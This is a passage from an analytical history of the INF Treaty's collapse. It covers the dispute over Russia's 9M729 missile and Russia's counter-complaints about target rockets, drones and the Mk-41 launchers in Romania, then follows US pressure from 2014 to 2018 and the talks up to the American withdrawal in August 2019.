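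Neither government was willing to release its flight data first. A detailed American list of flights and their distances would have shown Russia how well the United States could track its missiles. Russian flight records would have settled the question of range, and admitting a violation would have obliged Russia to destroy every 9M729 and every launcher of the same type. If the records showed that the missile could not exceed 480 kilometres, Russia had a strong reason to release them, because they could have saved a treaty it said it wanted to keep. Its failure to do so is evidence against its denials, but not conclusive evidence, because governments also keep the performance data of legal missiles secret.

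Experts met again in June 2018, outside the commission. Ryabkov said afterwards that the dialogue was becoming more "professional and serious", as Topychkanov and colleagues report. According to the State Department, Russia kept denying the violation at the meeting and made false allegations about American weapons.

### Russia's complaint about target rockets

Russia made three accusations of its own, about rockets used as targets, armed drones and a missile launcher in Romania. It had complained about the targets for years, but pressed its complaints harder after the American finding of July 2014. NTI (2019), an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, dates the complaint about the launcher to 28 July 2014, the day the United States made its finding public. American officials called all three an attempt to distract attention from the 9M729. The timing supports that view, but it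 does not show whether the complaints were correct, and a correct complaint would not have made the 9M729 legal.

Kevin Ryan, a retired American brigadier general, made the most thorough comparison of Russia's complaints with the treaty's text. In *After the INF Treaty*, Ryan (2017) rejected the complaint about drones, thought the one about target missiles deserved a review, and urged the United States to act on the launchers.

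The United States fires target rockets to test its missile defences, and some of them fly like intermediate-range ballistic missiles. Article VI of the treaty banned producing such missiles or their stages, the separate rocket sections that burn one after another. Paragraph 12 of Article VII exempted booster systems used in research, but only if they contained "existing types of booster stages". Russia argued that the United States was building and launching more targets than missile defence required, and could be using them to practise making and firing banned missiles.

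The United States replied that its targets were not weapons. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in December 2014 that the treaty expressly allowed the use of older stages in targets. The Congressional Research Service agreed that the targets had never carried warheads, and added that reusing guidance systems from scrapped missiles, another Russian complaint, was legal.

This answer works for Hera, the target Russia had first complained about, because the United States had built it from the motors of retired Minuteman II missiles. Ryan's doubts concerned a later series, the Flexible Target Family, for which the Pentagon had ordered new boosters because some of the old motors were more than 40 years old. New boosters do not look like "existing types". The United States could still reply that the treaty covered only missiles that someone had tested or deployed as weapons,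 a definition the two governments had confirmed in an exchange of notes in May 1988. But then it is unclear why the negotiators restricted research boosters to existing stages at all. Ryan claimed only that the new stages might be a violation. The militarily important point is that nobody produced evidence that the United States was turning targets into weapons.

### Armed drones

Russia's complaint about drones relied on Article II, which defines a cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays up by aerodynamic lift over most of its flight path. Read literally, the definition fits an armed American drone, which takes off from the ground, has no pilot on board, flies on wings and can deliver bombs at distances inside the banned range. The Russian foreign ministry said that American officials pretended not to understand the question.

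McKeon answered that drones are "two-way, reusable systems" that return after a mission, while a cruise missile destroys itself. The Congressional Research Service added that a drone carries weapons but is not itself a weapon, and that it leaves no launcher behind when it takes off. It also suggested that a drone may not count as "unmanned" because a pilot on the ground controls it. That argument is much weaker, since "unmanned" ordinarily means that nobody is on board.

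Ryan thought the Russian argument was bad logic, because a drone is not a cruise missile just because both are unmanned winged vehicles. This objection is a little hasty, since a legal definition normally covers everything that fits it. Ryan's stronger argument was that the treaty's text concerns missiles throughout, and the 1988 notes define a weapon-delivery vehicle as a ballistic or cruise missile. The negotiators in 1987 were not thinking of aircraft that could drop a bomb and land again.

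Russia was also developing armed drones, which would have been illegal under its own reading of the treaty. Even so, Ryan saw a real problem behind the complaint. Drones could now do a job that only missiles could do without a pilot when the treaty was signed, so part of the capability the treaty had removed from Europe was returning legally.

### The launchers in Romania

The third complaint concerned Aegis Ashore, a land version of the missile defence system on American warships. The site in Romania began operating in May 2016, and the United States planned another in Poland. Both were to use the Mk-41, a vertical launcher that can hold several kinds of missile. On ships it fires the SM-3, a ballistic missile interceptor that the treaty allowed on land, and the Tomahawk, a cruise missile with a range well inside the band the treaty banned on land.

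The ban on new launchers in Article VI depended on Article II, which defined a launcher of ground-launched cruise missiles as a fixed launcher or a mobile land-based mechanism "for launching" them. Russia argued that a launcher built to fire Tomahawks became illegal once it was installed on land, whatever it contained. It did not accept the Pentagon's assurance that the land version could not fire Tomahawks, and complained that the Americans refused to let technical experts discuss the matter.

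The United States answered that the Mk-41 had never launched a ground-launched cruise missile, because the Tomahawks it fired were naval ones. It also said that the launcher in Romania was different from the one on ships, sharing some structural parts but lacking the software, fire control hardware and support equipment to launch a Tomahawk.

The Congressional Research Service thought the first answer was right under the treaty, although it called the definitions "somewhat circular". A missile counted as ground-launched if it had flown from a launcher on land, and a launcher counted as illegal if it had fired a forbidden ground-launched missile. So long as no Tomahawk had flown from an Mk-41 on land, neither the missile nor the launcher was illegal. On this reading, the United States could have installed all the hardware it needed to launch Tomahawks from land and stayed within the treaty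 until the first launch.

Ryan rejected the second answer, arguing that the treaty listed missiles, launchers and support equipment separately and banned each of them, so the absence of the equipment could not make the launcher legal. A launcher physically able to fire a forbidden missile was, in this view, itself forbidden. According to Topychkanov and colleagues, Theodore Postol, another American expert, made the narrower claim that the sites would break the treaty if the United States equipped them with cruise missiles. The Congressional Research Service has the better argument on the text, because the treaty's rules for launchers refer to what a launcher has contained, fired or been tested with. But the dispute was close enough for informed Americans to disagree with their own government, which was not true of the dispute over the drones.

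This complaint was harder to dismiss for two other reasons. A launcher in Romania could hold cruise missiles able to reach Russian territory, whereas a target rocket on an American test range threatened nobody. Russia also could not check the American assurance, because it could not see the launcher's software from outside, just as American satellites could not see the 9M729's fuel capacity. The United States was asking Russia to trust its description of a system's limits while refusing to trust Russia's description of the 9M729. The American position was legally consistent, since the treaty judged a cruise missile by how far it could fly and a launcher by what it had launched, but it was easy to present as a double standard.

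In the defence budget for 2018, Congress then ordered the Pentagon to report on the cost of converting existing missiles into ground-launched intermediate-range ones. The Senate's draft had named the Tomahawk and the SM-3 as candidates, and Ryan expected Russian analysts to treat this as proof that they had been right.

Ryan proposed changing the launchers visibly and permanently so that they could fire an SM-3 but not a Tomahawk. The treaty set a precedent by requiring launchers for testing naval missiles on land to look different from operational ones. The Congressional Research Service also suggested that the United States might take extra steps for political reasons, even though the treaty did not require them. Washington stuck to written and verbal assurances, and in January 2019 it rejected a Russian offer to exchange demonstrations of the launcher and the 9M729.

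Ryan went too far in suggesting that the difference between the two countries' conduct might be "negligible". Russia had tested and deployed a forbidden missile, while the United States had a launcher that held interceptors and had never been tested with a cruise missile on land. Modifying the launcher would probably not have persuaded Russia to scrap the 9M729. But it would have cost the United States little and removed the only Russian complaint that many Western experts thought reasonable.

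## The attempts to press Russia back into compliance, 2014 to 2018

While the two governments traded accusations, politicians and experts in Washington argued about how to make Russia give up the missile. On 17 July 2014, eleven days before the public accusation, a subcommittee of the House of Representatives held a hearing titled "After Detection--What?" Fred Iklé, an American strategist, had asked that question in 1961 about governments that catch a treaty partner cheating. According to the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* (2015), the three witnesses had not seen the secret evidence. They disagreed about a good deal, but none of them advised leaving the treaty at once.

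### What the experts proposed

Stephen Rademaker had negotiated with Russian officials as assistant secretary of state for arms control under George W. Bush, and they had complained to him, as Ivanov did to Gates, that the treaty was unfair to Russia. He concluded that Russia was looking for a way out. He thought an American withdrawal would therefore reward Russia, and he wanted to make Moscow "take the international political and diplomatic hit" for ending the treaty. He urged the Obama administration to stop protecting its plans for further nuclear cuts and to recruit the allies for a campaign of diplomatic pressure. If Russia's missiles later endangered American security, he would consider withdrawal, missile defences or new American missiles.

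Steven Pifer of the Brookings Institution also wanted the United States to stay in the treaty, mainly for military reasons. The Pentagon had no plans for a land-based intermediate-range missile. Developing one would take years and use money meant for other weapons, and it could reach Russia only from the territory of allies who would probably refuse to host it. If the treaty ended, only Russia would have a missile ready to deploy.

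Pifer recommended talks between ministers, a session of the Special Verification Commission, and briefings for every country within the missile's range, including China and India. He wanted the German chancellor and the Chinese president to raise the matter with Putin. In written answers after the hearing, he added that the Pentagon could study whether a new missile was feasible, since the prospect of a "Pershing III" might remind Moscow why it had signed the treaty. He did not think the United States should keep to the treaty forever while Russia broke it, and suggested that it might be time to reconsider if Russia deployed the missile.

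Jim Thomas of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute, wanted a stronger threat. He proposed a new version of NATO's 1979 dual-track decision. The United States would try to bring China and other countries into the ban, or else amend the treaty to allow conventional missiles with ranges up to 2,000 kilometres outside Europe. Meanwhile it would prepare its own missiles. The army could first put some on barges, which the treaty allowed, and move them ashore if the treaty ended.

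A few weeks later, in *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, James Acton (2014) of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, argued for responding with defences. He wrote that withdrawing from the INF Treaty would do Moscow "a big favor", and that the United States already had cruise missiles of this range on ships and aircraft. He also opposed retaliating through New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, because Russia might then stop the inspections it provided for. American analysts could not follow Russia's nuclear forces through the Russian press in the way that Russian analysts could follow American forces in the newspapers.

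Acton suggested giving Russia about six months to take corrective action. If it did not, the United States would test JLENS, a system of tethered airships carrying radars that detect cruise missiles, on the territory of an Eastern European ally. If Russia deployed the missile, the United States could base the system there permanently, with more interceptors. This plan would have made the missile less useful to Russia rather than punishing Russia for having it, and it required no new offensive weapons. But defending a continent against low-flying missiles is expensive. In his 2017 *Prepared Statement* to Congress, Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on the dispute in Obama's government, called it "highly questionable" whether broad cruise missile defences in Europe would ever be cost-effective.

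### Two years of reviewing options

The Obama administration spent the following months studying its choices. In December 2014 Brian McKeon, the Pentagon official who had answered Russia's complaints about drones and target rockets, told the House that the violation "will not be ignored". He said the government was "actively reviewing potential economic measures", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Assessing Military Responses to Russian INF Violations* reported. The military's Joint Staff had also assessed the threat to the allies, and its options included building defences against cruise missiles and developing new American intermediate-range missiles. The Pentagon sent its results to the White House in early 2015, and the administration kept them secret.

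One of these options, putting new land-based missiles in Europe, worried Moscow. After the Associated Press reported on 4 June 2015 that the United States might do this, the Kremlin's spokesman said that Moscow "placed much attention" on the report. In Brookings' *Calling foul*, Pifer took this as a sign that the idea made the Russian defence ministry nervous, though he thought the United States was unlikely to go through with it. The reaction is weak evidence that the threat would have worked, because Viktor Zavarzin, a member of the Russian parliament's defence committee, responded by promising retaliation, and nobody in Moscow offered to give up the missile.

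By December 2015 the Pentagon had made its response part of its general planning against Russia. McKeon told the House that it was making investments "that we will make irrespective of Russia's decisions" about the treaty. This made military sense, because Russia had annexed Crimea and was fighting in eastern Ukraine, and the 9M729 was a small part of the danger. But as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, Russia had less reason to comply if the United States was going to strengthen its forces in Europe anyway. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Broadens Response on INF Treaty* quotes a critic who concluded that there would be "no action on the violation of the INF Treaty". McKeon replied that Russian officials would notice the investments and begin to see that cheating was not making them safer.

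Rose Gottemoeller told the same hearing that the public accusation had already imposed "significant costs" on Russia, and that Moscow was not free to pursue the missile without constraint. Russia had not yet deployed the missile, but did so a year later. Exposure may have delayed the deployment, but Russia had only just finished its tests in 2015, and the time needed to produce missiles and train crews could explain the delay equally well. She also said the administration was still considering economic measures, a year after McKeon had called the review active. In *Russia’s Nuclear Treaty Violations and the Obama Administration’s Tepid Response*, Poortinga (2015) complained that, despite long questioning, committee members could not get officials to say what they were doing beyond urging Russia to comply and strengthening American forces in Eastern Europe.

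### What Congress did

Congress had been more impatient from the start. Bills introduced in both chambers in July 2014 would have started research on a new American missile and a search for bases. In the defence act for 2015, Congress asked only for reports. The chairman opened the House Armed Services Committee's December 2015 hearing, *Russian Arms Control Cheating*, by saying that Congress had "not been sitting idle". The Congressional Research Service describes what Congress put into each year's defence act.

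| Defence act for | Main provisions on the missile |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Stated that keeping the treaty was in the American interest. Required the president to report on a plan for resolving the violation, and the Pentagon to report on military responses. |
| 2016 | Stated that efforts to bring Russia back "cannot be open-ended". Required a plan for defences, for weapons to destroy the missiles before launch, and for weapons to threaten Russia in return. |
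| 2017 | Withheld $10 million from the president's executive office until the Pentagon had made "meaningful development" of such capabilities. |
| 2018 | Authorised $58 million to develop them. Ordered a programme for a conventional, road-mobile cruise missile of the banned range. Required a report on possible sanctions against the Russians responsible. |
| 2019 | Required the president to determine whether Russia was in material breach. Stated that the United States was legally entitled to suspend the treaty. |

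For three years these acts put more pressure on the American government than on Russia. The $10 million penalty in the 2017 act fell on the White House. Congress ordered a new missile only in the act for 2018, after Russia had deployed its own. The $58 million in that act had to cover all three kinds of response, and was a tiny part of a defence budget of several hundred billion dollars. Senator Tom Cotton had proposed $500 million in early 2017, in a bill that would also have helped the United States transfer intermediate-range missiles to its allies.

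Congress also stopped short of ending the treaty itself. The House wanted the 2018 act to declare that the ban would no longer bind the United States under American law if the president found that Russia had tested or still possessed the missile, but the final act left this out.

### The strategy of December 2017

The Trump administration reviewed the treaty during its first year. Tennis (2017) reported in *U.S. May Act on Russian INF Violation* that by mid-2017 officials were hinting at military measures to press Russia. On 8 December 2017, the thirtieth anniversary of the treaty's signing, the administration announced the result of its review, an "integrated strategy" with diplomatic, military and economic parts. The State Department said that the United States "cannot stand still" while Russia developed the missile (The Washington Times, 2017).

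The diplomatic part was mainly the December session of the Special Verification Commission, which settled nothing. On 15 December, NATO's governing council issued its *Statement by the North Atlantic Council* (2017), supporting the United States and affirming that it was complying with the treaty.

For the military part, the Pentagon began reviewing concepts for a conventional ground-launched missile with a range the treaty banned. The treaty did not prohibit research, so the United States could take this work quite far without breaking it, but Russia called the work a violation.

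The economic part took effect on 20 December, when the Commerce Department published a rule adding two Russian companies to its Entity List. They were Novator, which had designed the missile, and Titan-Barrikady of Volgograd. According to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2017), they had produced the missile system and its launcher for the Russian defence ministry. Once they were listed, anyone sending them goods covered by American export controls needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse. Greene (2018) reports in *Russian Companies Supporting New Cruise Missile Added to BIS Entity List* that the bureau had never before listed a company over the INF Treaty.

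The strategy was better designed than the Pentagon's earlier approach in one respect, because it gave Russia something to gain by complying. The administration promised to drop both the research and the economic measures if Russia did so. But the gain was small, because the listing restricted what two arms makers could buy, while their customer, the Russian defence ministry, could go on ordering missiles. Russia had also finished testing the 9M729 two years earlier, so a shortage of American parts could at most have slowed production, and there is no public sign that it did. Press reports suggest that Russia had two battalions with the missile at the end of 2016 and four by 2019.

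### Why the pressure was weak

A government that wants to keep a banned weapon will weigh the weapon's value against the losses it could avoid by giving the weapon up. If Russia would suffer a penalty whether or not it destroyed the missile, the penalty gave it no reason to destroy it. Let V be the missile's value to Russia, K the losses Russia suffers if it keeps the missile, and G the losses it suffers even if it gives the missile up. Complying makes sense for Russia only if K − G is greater than V.

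Most of the pressure on Russia in these years would have been the same whether it kept the missile or gave it up. The West had imposed heavy sanctions over Crimea and eastern Ukraine, and would not have lifted them in exchange for the missile. The Pentagon was going to make its investments in Europe anyway. The only pressure that depended on the missile was some embarrassment, the trade restrictions on two companies, and a research programme that might one day produce an American missile.

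One reason American officials did not add more was that they did not think the missile mattered much militarily. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, told senators in early 2017 that it would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", although he warned that tolerating the violation could undermine every other arms control agreement. Wolfsthal also doubted that a limited number of the missiles was strategically significant. If they were right, an expensive response was hard to justify. But the missile could still have been worth a lot to the Russian government, and that value, V, is what Russia had to give up to comply. Mattis did not call the situation "untenable" until October 2018, when he said that the United States would have to match the missile if Russia kept it.

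A second reason was that the allies could block the most frightening response, the deployment of American missiles on their territory, and Moscow could follow the difficulty in the news. *Now Is Not the Time to Back Out of Arms-Control Deals*, an article by three retired American generals in The National Interest, called it "far from certain" that allies in Europe or Asia would accept the missiles. Pifer recalled that the deployments of the 1980s had only narrowly succeeded, and that some American officials had feared they would tear NATO apart. In November 2018 a group of Democratic senators tried to use this difficulty to stop the new missile, with a bill that would have cut off its funding until the administration named an ally formally willing to host it. In March 2019, according to press reports, American officials had still not discussed hosting with the allies.

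The allies also applied little economic pressure. According to Wolfsthal, European governments said they had no legal basis for sanctions over a treaty they were not party to. As late as October 2018, NATO's secretary general said only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment".

The United States also did not want to damage its other work with Russia, which in 2014 included limiting Iran's nuclear programme, destroying Syria's chemical weapons and carrying out New START. Some critics wanted to suspend the American reductions under New START until Russia complied. The United States would then have lost its inspections, and the option disappeared in February 2018, when both countries completed their cuts. Wolfsthal also advised against tying the Crimea sanctions to the missile, because this would have made the Ukraine conflict harder to settle. He did propose limiting Russia's rights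 under the Open Skies Treaty until Russia complied. The treaty lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, and he chose it partly to give European governments, who valued those flights, a stronger interest in the missile dispute.

The remaining threat was to end the INF Treaty. If Rademaker was right that Russian officials wanted to be rid of it, carrying out the threat would have given them what they wanted and left Washington with the blame. Russia did say it wanted to keep the treaty, and the prospect of American missiles in Europe plainly worried it. Most likely, Russia's first choice was a treaty that bound only the United States, its second was no treaty, and its last was a treaty it had to obey.

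### Whether stronger pressure would have worked

Some critics believed that the United States could have changed Russia's mind but never seriously tried. Thomas Moore, who had worked on arms control for the Republicans on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, made this case in August 2014 in War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty*. Supporters of patience cited Ronald Reagan, who kept negotiating with the Soviet Union despite its violations. Moore answered that Reagan had put new missiles in Europe before he obtained the treaty. He complained that Obama had "no strategy apart from sending a letter to Putin".

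Moore also rejected the favourite precedent of those who advised patience, including Pifer. The United States had complained for years about a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk while still complying with the treaty that the radar violated, and in 1990 the Soviet Union began to dismantle the radar. Moore thought the Soviet Union had wanted that treaty, which limited missile defences, more than the United States did, whereas it was not clear that Russia wanted the INF Treaty at all. This is a good objection, because patience works only if the violator would lose something when the other side gives up the treaty.

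The dates support the critics. The first economic measure and the first order to develop an American counterpart to the Russian missile both came about six years after the Obama administration reportedly concluded that the tests broke the treaty. It is therefore true only that rather mild pressure failed.

It is harder to believe that a stronger version of the same policy would have succeeded. Reagan's missiles worked because NATO's governments held to their 1979 decision despite the protests, and even then the Soviet Union took eight years to sign a treaty. Thomas thought the allies might agree again if Russia threatened them, but nothing in their behaviour between 2014 and 2018 suggests they would have. Washington also delayed briefing them and kept its evidence secret, which cannot have helped.

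If there was a good moment for coercion, it was before December 2016, when Russia still denied that the missile existed and so could have cancelled the programme without admitting anything. After Russia deployed the missile, Washington demanded that it destroy every missile and launcher and let others verify this, which would have amounted to a public confession. Wolfsthal, who had no quick solution, told Congress that the deployment made it "very difficult to see how the INF Treaty can be preserved".

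## The last talks and the American withdrawal, October 2018 to August 2019

On 20 October 2018, a reporter in Elko, Nevada, asked President Trump whether his national security adviser, John Bolton, would tell the Russian government that the United States was leaving the INF Treaty. Trump replied that Russia had broken the treaty for years and that "we're going to terminate the agreement" (Trump 2018, *Remarks in an Exchange With Reporters in Elko, Nevada*). He said the United States would develop the banned missiles unless Russia and China both agreed that nobody should. Ten months earlier, his administration had promised to keep working to preserve the treaty.

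Most allied governments reacted unhappily. The French foreign ministry warned against "hasty unilateral decisions", and Heiko Maas, the German foreign minister, called the announcement regrettable, according to Taheran's (2019) collection of reactions for the Arms Control Association. Britain's defence secretary, Gavin Williamson, sided with Washington. Bolton delivered the message in Moscow on 23 October. DW reported that the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later said American officials had called the decision irreversible and "not an invitation to dialogue".

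### The sixty-day deadline

NATO's foreign ministers met in Brussels on 4 December. Several allies, led by Germany, pressed Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, to give diplomacy one more chance. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018) describes a bargain in which Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to comply and the ministers, in turn, formally declared it in material breach. NATO's *Statement on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) ends with the sentence "It is now up to Russia to preserve the INF Treaty."

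Pompeo said that the United States would not test, produce or deploy banned missiles during the 60 days. If Russia had not complied by then, the United States would suspend its obligations and give the six months' notice of withdrawal that the treaty required.

Few people expected the deadline to work. In the State Department's *Briefing on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF)* (2018), held two days later, the American ambassador in Moscow, Jon Huntsman, said there was no reason to believe Russia would come back into compliance, and that the government was "moving ahead with implementing the President's October 20 decision". He also pointed out that the United States had never before set Russia a deadline. Unlike most of the earlier pressure, the deadline threatened a loss that Russia could avoid by complying, but that loss was the end of a treaty Russian officials had complained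 about for more than a decade.

The American terms also became stricter. Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the same briefing that Russia could get rid of the missile or the launcher, or change the system so that it could not exceed the permitted range. On 24 January 2019 she said that Russia had to destroy the missile and that there was "no way to alter it", according to Defense Daily.

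### The Geneva offer

Thompson and Sergey Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, met in Geneva on 15 January for a little over two hours. Press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service describe a Russian offer to trade demonstrations. Russia would display the 9M729 and show that it could not reach the ranges the treaty banned, and the United States would show that its Mk-41 launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The American delegation refused and insisted that Russia verifiably destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting equipment.

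It is unclear how much Russia was offering. The Moscow Times (2019) reported Thompson as saying that Russia had proposed only a "static display", a look at the system on the ground. In *Russia Ready to Show US 'Unprecedented Transparency' Over SSC-8 Missile* (2019), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, Ryabkov spoke of a presentation and a briefing, which he said went beyond anything the treaty required. He wanted "practical steps" on the launchers in return.

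In TASS's *US demands to dig deep into Russia’s missile sector inadmissible*, Ryabkov also said Russia would not destroy the missile under American supervision because this would let American specialists study Russia's current work on improving its missiles. Both countries had accepted foreign inspectors at the destruction of their missiles between 1988 and 1991, so the demand was not unusual under this treaty. But the 9M729 closely resembles the Kalibr missile that the Russian navy still uses, so Russia did have secrets to protect.

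### Why a parked missile cannot prove its range

Thompson compared the proposed display to judging how far a car can go by looking at it. A cruise missile's range is roughly the weight of fuel it carries divided by the weight it burns per kilometre. A missile half a metre wide might realistically burn a quarter of a kilogram per kilometre. At that rate, it needs 120 kilograms of fuel to fly 480 kilometres and 500 kilograms to fly 2,000. The smaller amount would take up less than a metre of the missile's length, and the larger about three metres. Somebody looking at the outside of a missile seven or eight metres long cannot tell how much of it is fuel tank and how much is warhead.

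A test flight would not settle the question of the missile's range either, since it shows only a minimum. According to RFE/RL's *U.S. Official Accuses Russia Of Stonewalling On Missile Treaty Demands*, the United States had given Russia a plan for a "verifiable" range test, and Russia responded with its own plan. Thompson rejected it because Russia would have chosen the missile and the fuel, and would therefore have controlled the result.

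To show that the missile was legal, inspectors would have needed an upper limit on its range, which they could have calculated by measuring the fuel tank and examining the engine. Steven Pifer of the Brookings Institution argued in *The blame game begins over the INF Treaty's demise* that the two sides should have negotiated a look inside the missile, with procedures to ensure that Russia exhibited a real 9M729. The simplest safeguard would have been to let the inspectors pick a missile from a deployed battalion.

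Arms control experts had also discussed a fuller exchange in unofficial talks, and a journalist asked Thompson about it at the December briefing. Russian experts would visit the American site, and the United States might modify the launcher so that it could not fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. In return, Russia would take a 9M729 apart for American experts and perhaps reduce the missile's range. Thompson replied that the two sides had discussed some of these ideas in the Special Verification Commission but had got nowhere because Russia would not admit to a violation.

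Inspectors could have checked fairly easily whether the American launchers in Romania held Tomahawks by looking inside them, but they would have needed to return regularly because the United States could have loaded missiles later. Proving that the launchers could not fire Tomahawks would have been harder, because that depended partly on software. In January 2022, the United States offered to discuss ways to confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the Romanian and Polish sites. In return, it wanted similar access to two Russian missile bases of its choice, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S., NATO Security Proposals*. Washington was therefore willing to discuss such an exchange, at least three years later.

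Even a thorough inspection might not have ended the dispute. American officials believed that the 9M729 had already flown a forbidden distance, so if inspectors had found a small fuel tank, those officials could have suspected that Russia had rebuilt the missile for the inspection. If inspectors had found a large tank, Russia would have had to destroy the whole force. Russia also had little reason to accept the American range test once Thompson had said that the United States would accept only the missile's destruction, because passing the test would not have saved it.

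### The display of 23 January

Eight days after the Geneva meeting, Russia held its display anyway, for journalists and foreign military attachés at Kubinka, outside Moscow. Lieutenant General Mikhail Matveyevsky, who commanded the missile troops and artillery, said that the 9M729's extra 53 centimetres of length held no fuel, and that its heavier warhead made its range ten kilometres shorter than that of the undisputed 9M728.

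The Russian officers exhibited two canisters, and Pifer noted that outsiders could not tell whether they contained missiles. The only view of the inside was a cutaway diagram. This matters because, on the rough figures above, an extra 53 centimetres of fuel tank would add about 300 kilometres to the missile's range and put it well over the limit.

The United States and most of its NATO allies refused to attend Russia's briefing on the 9M729 missile. In TASS's *US believes that Russia tested 9M729 missile for range beyond 500 km*, an American embassy spokesperson said that Russia had controlled the briefing and could alter any technical detail. Pavel Podvig, a Geneva researcher who had long criticised American secrecy, thought this kind of answer was inadequate. In *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile*, Podvig (2019) argued that Russia had now made specific claims, above all that every relevant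 test had stayed under the 500 km limit. He thought the United States should say exactly which claims were false, but did not expect it to do so.

Pifer called the rejection of the Geneva offer a mistake. He thought Washington should have accepted it and then bargained for better terms, including a demonstration of its own launcher. He saw only a small chance that this would have saved the treaty, and the sealed canisters suggest that Russia was not ready to open the missile. But the United States had little to lose by asking, and a Russian refusal would have been useful evidence to show European voters.

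### Suspension and the last six months

Ryabkov and Thompson met once more, in Beijing, and on 31 January Ryabkov reported "no progress". On 2 February the United States suspended its obligations because of Russia's material breach and gave formal notice of withdrawal. Suspension alone would have allowed it to test and deploy missiles while leaving a treaty to return to. Thompson said, however, that the withdrawal could be reversed until August.

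In January Ryabkov had called an American suspension legally invalid. On 2 February Putin nevertheless announced that Russia would suspend the treaty too. He told his ministers not to propose any more talks on the subject and to wait until the Americans were ready for an "equal and meaningful dialogue". He signed the formal order on 4 March. For its last six months, the treaty was formally in force, but neither country considered itself bound by it.

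Meetings still continued. Topychkanov and Davis, in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament*, list talks between the two countries' top generals in Vienna in March, a visit by Pompeo to Sochi in May and another meeting between Ryabkov and Thompson in Prague in June. None made progress. The Special Verification Commission did not meet in 2019.

NATO kept urging Russia to comply, but in February and again in June it said it did not intend to deploy new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. This reassured European voters, many of whom remembered the protests of the 1980s. It also meant Russia knew in advance that NATO did not intend to repeat the deployment that had helped produce the treaty. Conventional American missiles were still possible, but no government had agreed to host them.

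The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. NATO said that Russia bore "sole responsibility". Three days later, Putin said that the United States bore all the responsibility.

### Why the United States left

The official reason for withdrawing was Russia's violation. Two days after the Elko announcement, Trump said, "I'm terminating the agreement because they terminated the agreement" (Lucas 2018, *Trump Scolds Russia on Nukes, Promises 10% Tax Cut*). Without the violation, the United States could not have suspended the treaty for material breach, and its allies would have been very unlikely to support withdrawal. But the violation does not explain the timing. The administration had reviewed the missile in 2017 and decided to stay in the treaty. American commanders still did not regard the missile as a major change in the military balance, although Russia had deployed more of them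 since then.

A second explanation is China, which had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a strong incentive to leave. Trump mentioned China at Elko, and in February 2019 he spoke of negotiating a different agreement "adding China and others". China was unlikely to join, since its foreign ministry had just said that it opposed extending the treaty to more countries. Russia and the United States had jointly proposed a wider ban at the United Nations in 2007, but neither had put much effort into it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump’s Counterproductive Decision to “Terminate” the INF Treaty*.

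The American armed forces probably did not need land-based missiles to deal with China. General Paul Selva, the second-highest American officer, had said that they could already hit targets there from ships and aircraft. The China explanation also fits badly with the 60-day ultimatum, which required nothing of China. If China was the main reason for leaving, Russian compliance would not have removed that reason, and the 60 days were mostly for the benefit of the allies.

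Critics of the administration offered a third explanation, that some of its officials disliked arms control in itself. Bolton had long criticised the INF Treaty and New START. The Arms Control Association's *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty* reports that the decision was made quickly and showed Bolton's influence. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, also thought Bolton was behind it, and Adam Smith, a leading Democrat in the House of Representatives, spoke of an "ideological aversion to arms control". Huntsman denied that the United States was abandoning arms control and said it needed a reliable partner.

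These explanations are compatible. The violation made withdrawal legally and politically possible, and concern about China made it attractive. Bolton's influence probably best explains the sudden change in October 2018, and perhaps the lack of interest in a compromise afterwards. The point about Bolton is an inference from the dates and other politicians' statements, because there is no conclusive public record of the internal debate.

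### The argument over leaving

Supporters of withdrawal thought it absurd for the United States to obey a ban that Russia ignored. Pompeo said it made "no sense" to stay in a treaty that limited the American response, DW reported. In *U.S. Declares Russia in Violation of Nuclear-Missile Treaty, Threatens Pullout*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Callender (2018) added that sanctions had failed and that only the United States was holding back while Russia, China, Iran and North Korea built such missiles. Senator Tom Cotton agreed, and more than 40 House Republicans signed a letter calling for immediate withdrawal.

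Thompson argued more broadly that if the United States tolerated the violation, every future treaty partner would learn that cheating had no consequences. But withdrawing also freed Russia from the ban. Representative Jim Cooper, a Democrat, asked whether a teacher who catches a student cheating "suddenly" decides that the test does not count. Withdrawal would punish Russia only if the United States then built missiles that Russia feared and found somewhere to base them.

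Opponents doubted that it could. Representative Brad Sherman, another Democrat, argued that Russia would gain more from the end of the treaty, because it could deploy freely while American allies in Europe and Asia showed "no appetite" for hosting missiles. George Shultz, who had been Reagan's secretary of state when the treaty was signed, wanted to "fix it, not kill it". Others feared that withdrawal would endanger New START, which was due to expire in 2021. But General Joseph Dunford, the highest-ranking American officer, said that it would be very difficult to extend New START while Russia was violating the INF Treaty, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Must Scrap or Alter Missiles to Comply With INF Treaty* (2018).

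Frank Rose, a senior arms control official under Obama, complained in The World's *How Trump’s exit from a Cold War-era treaty could trigger a 3-way* (2018) that the withdrawal announcement made Washington look responsible for destroying the treaty. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment put most of the blame on Russia, but expected the United States to get "the lion's share of international criticism" for not trying harder to save the treaty. NATO's December statement repaired some of this damage, at least among governments.

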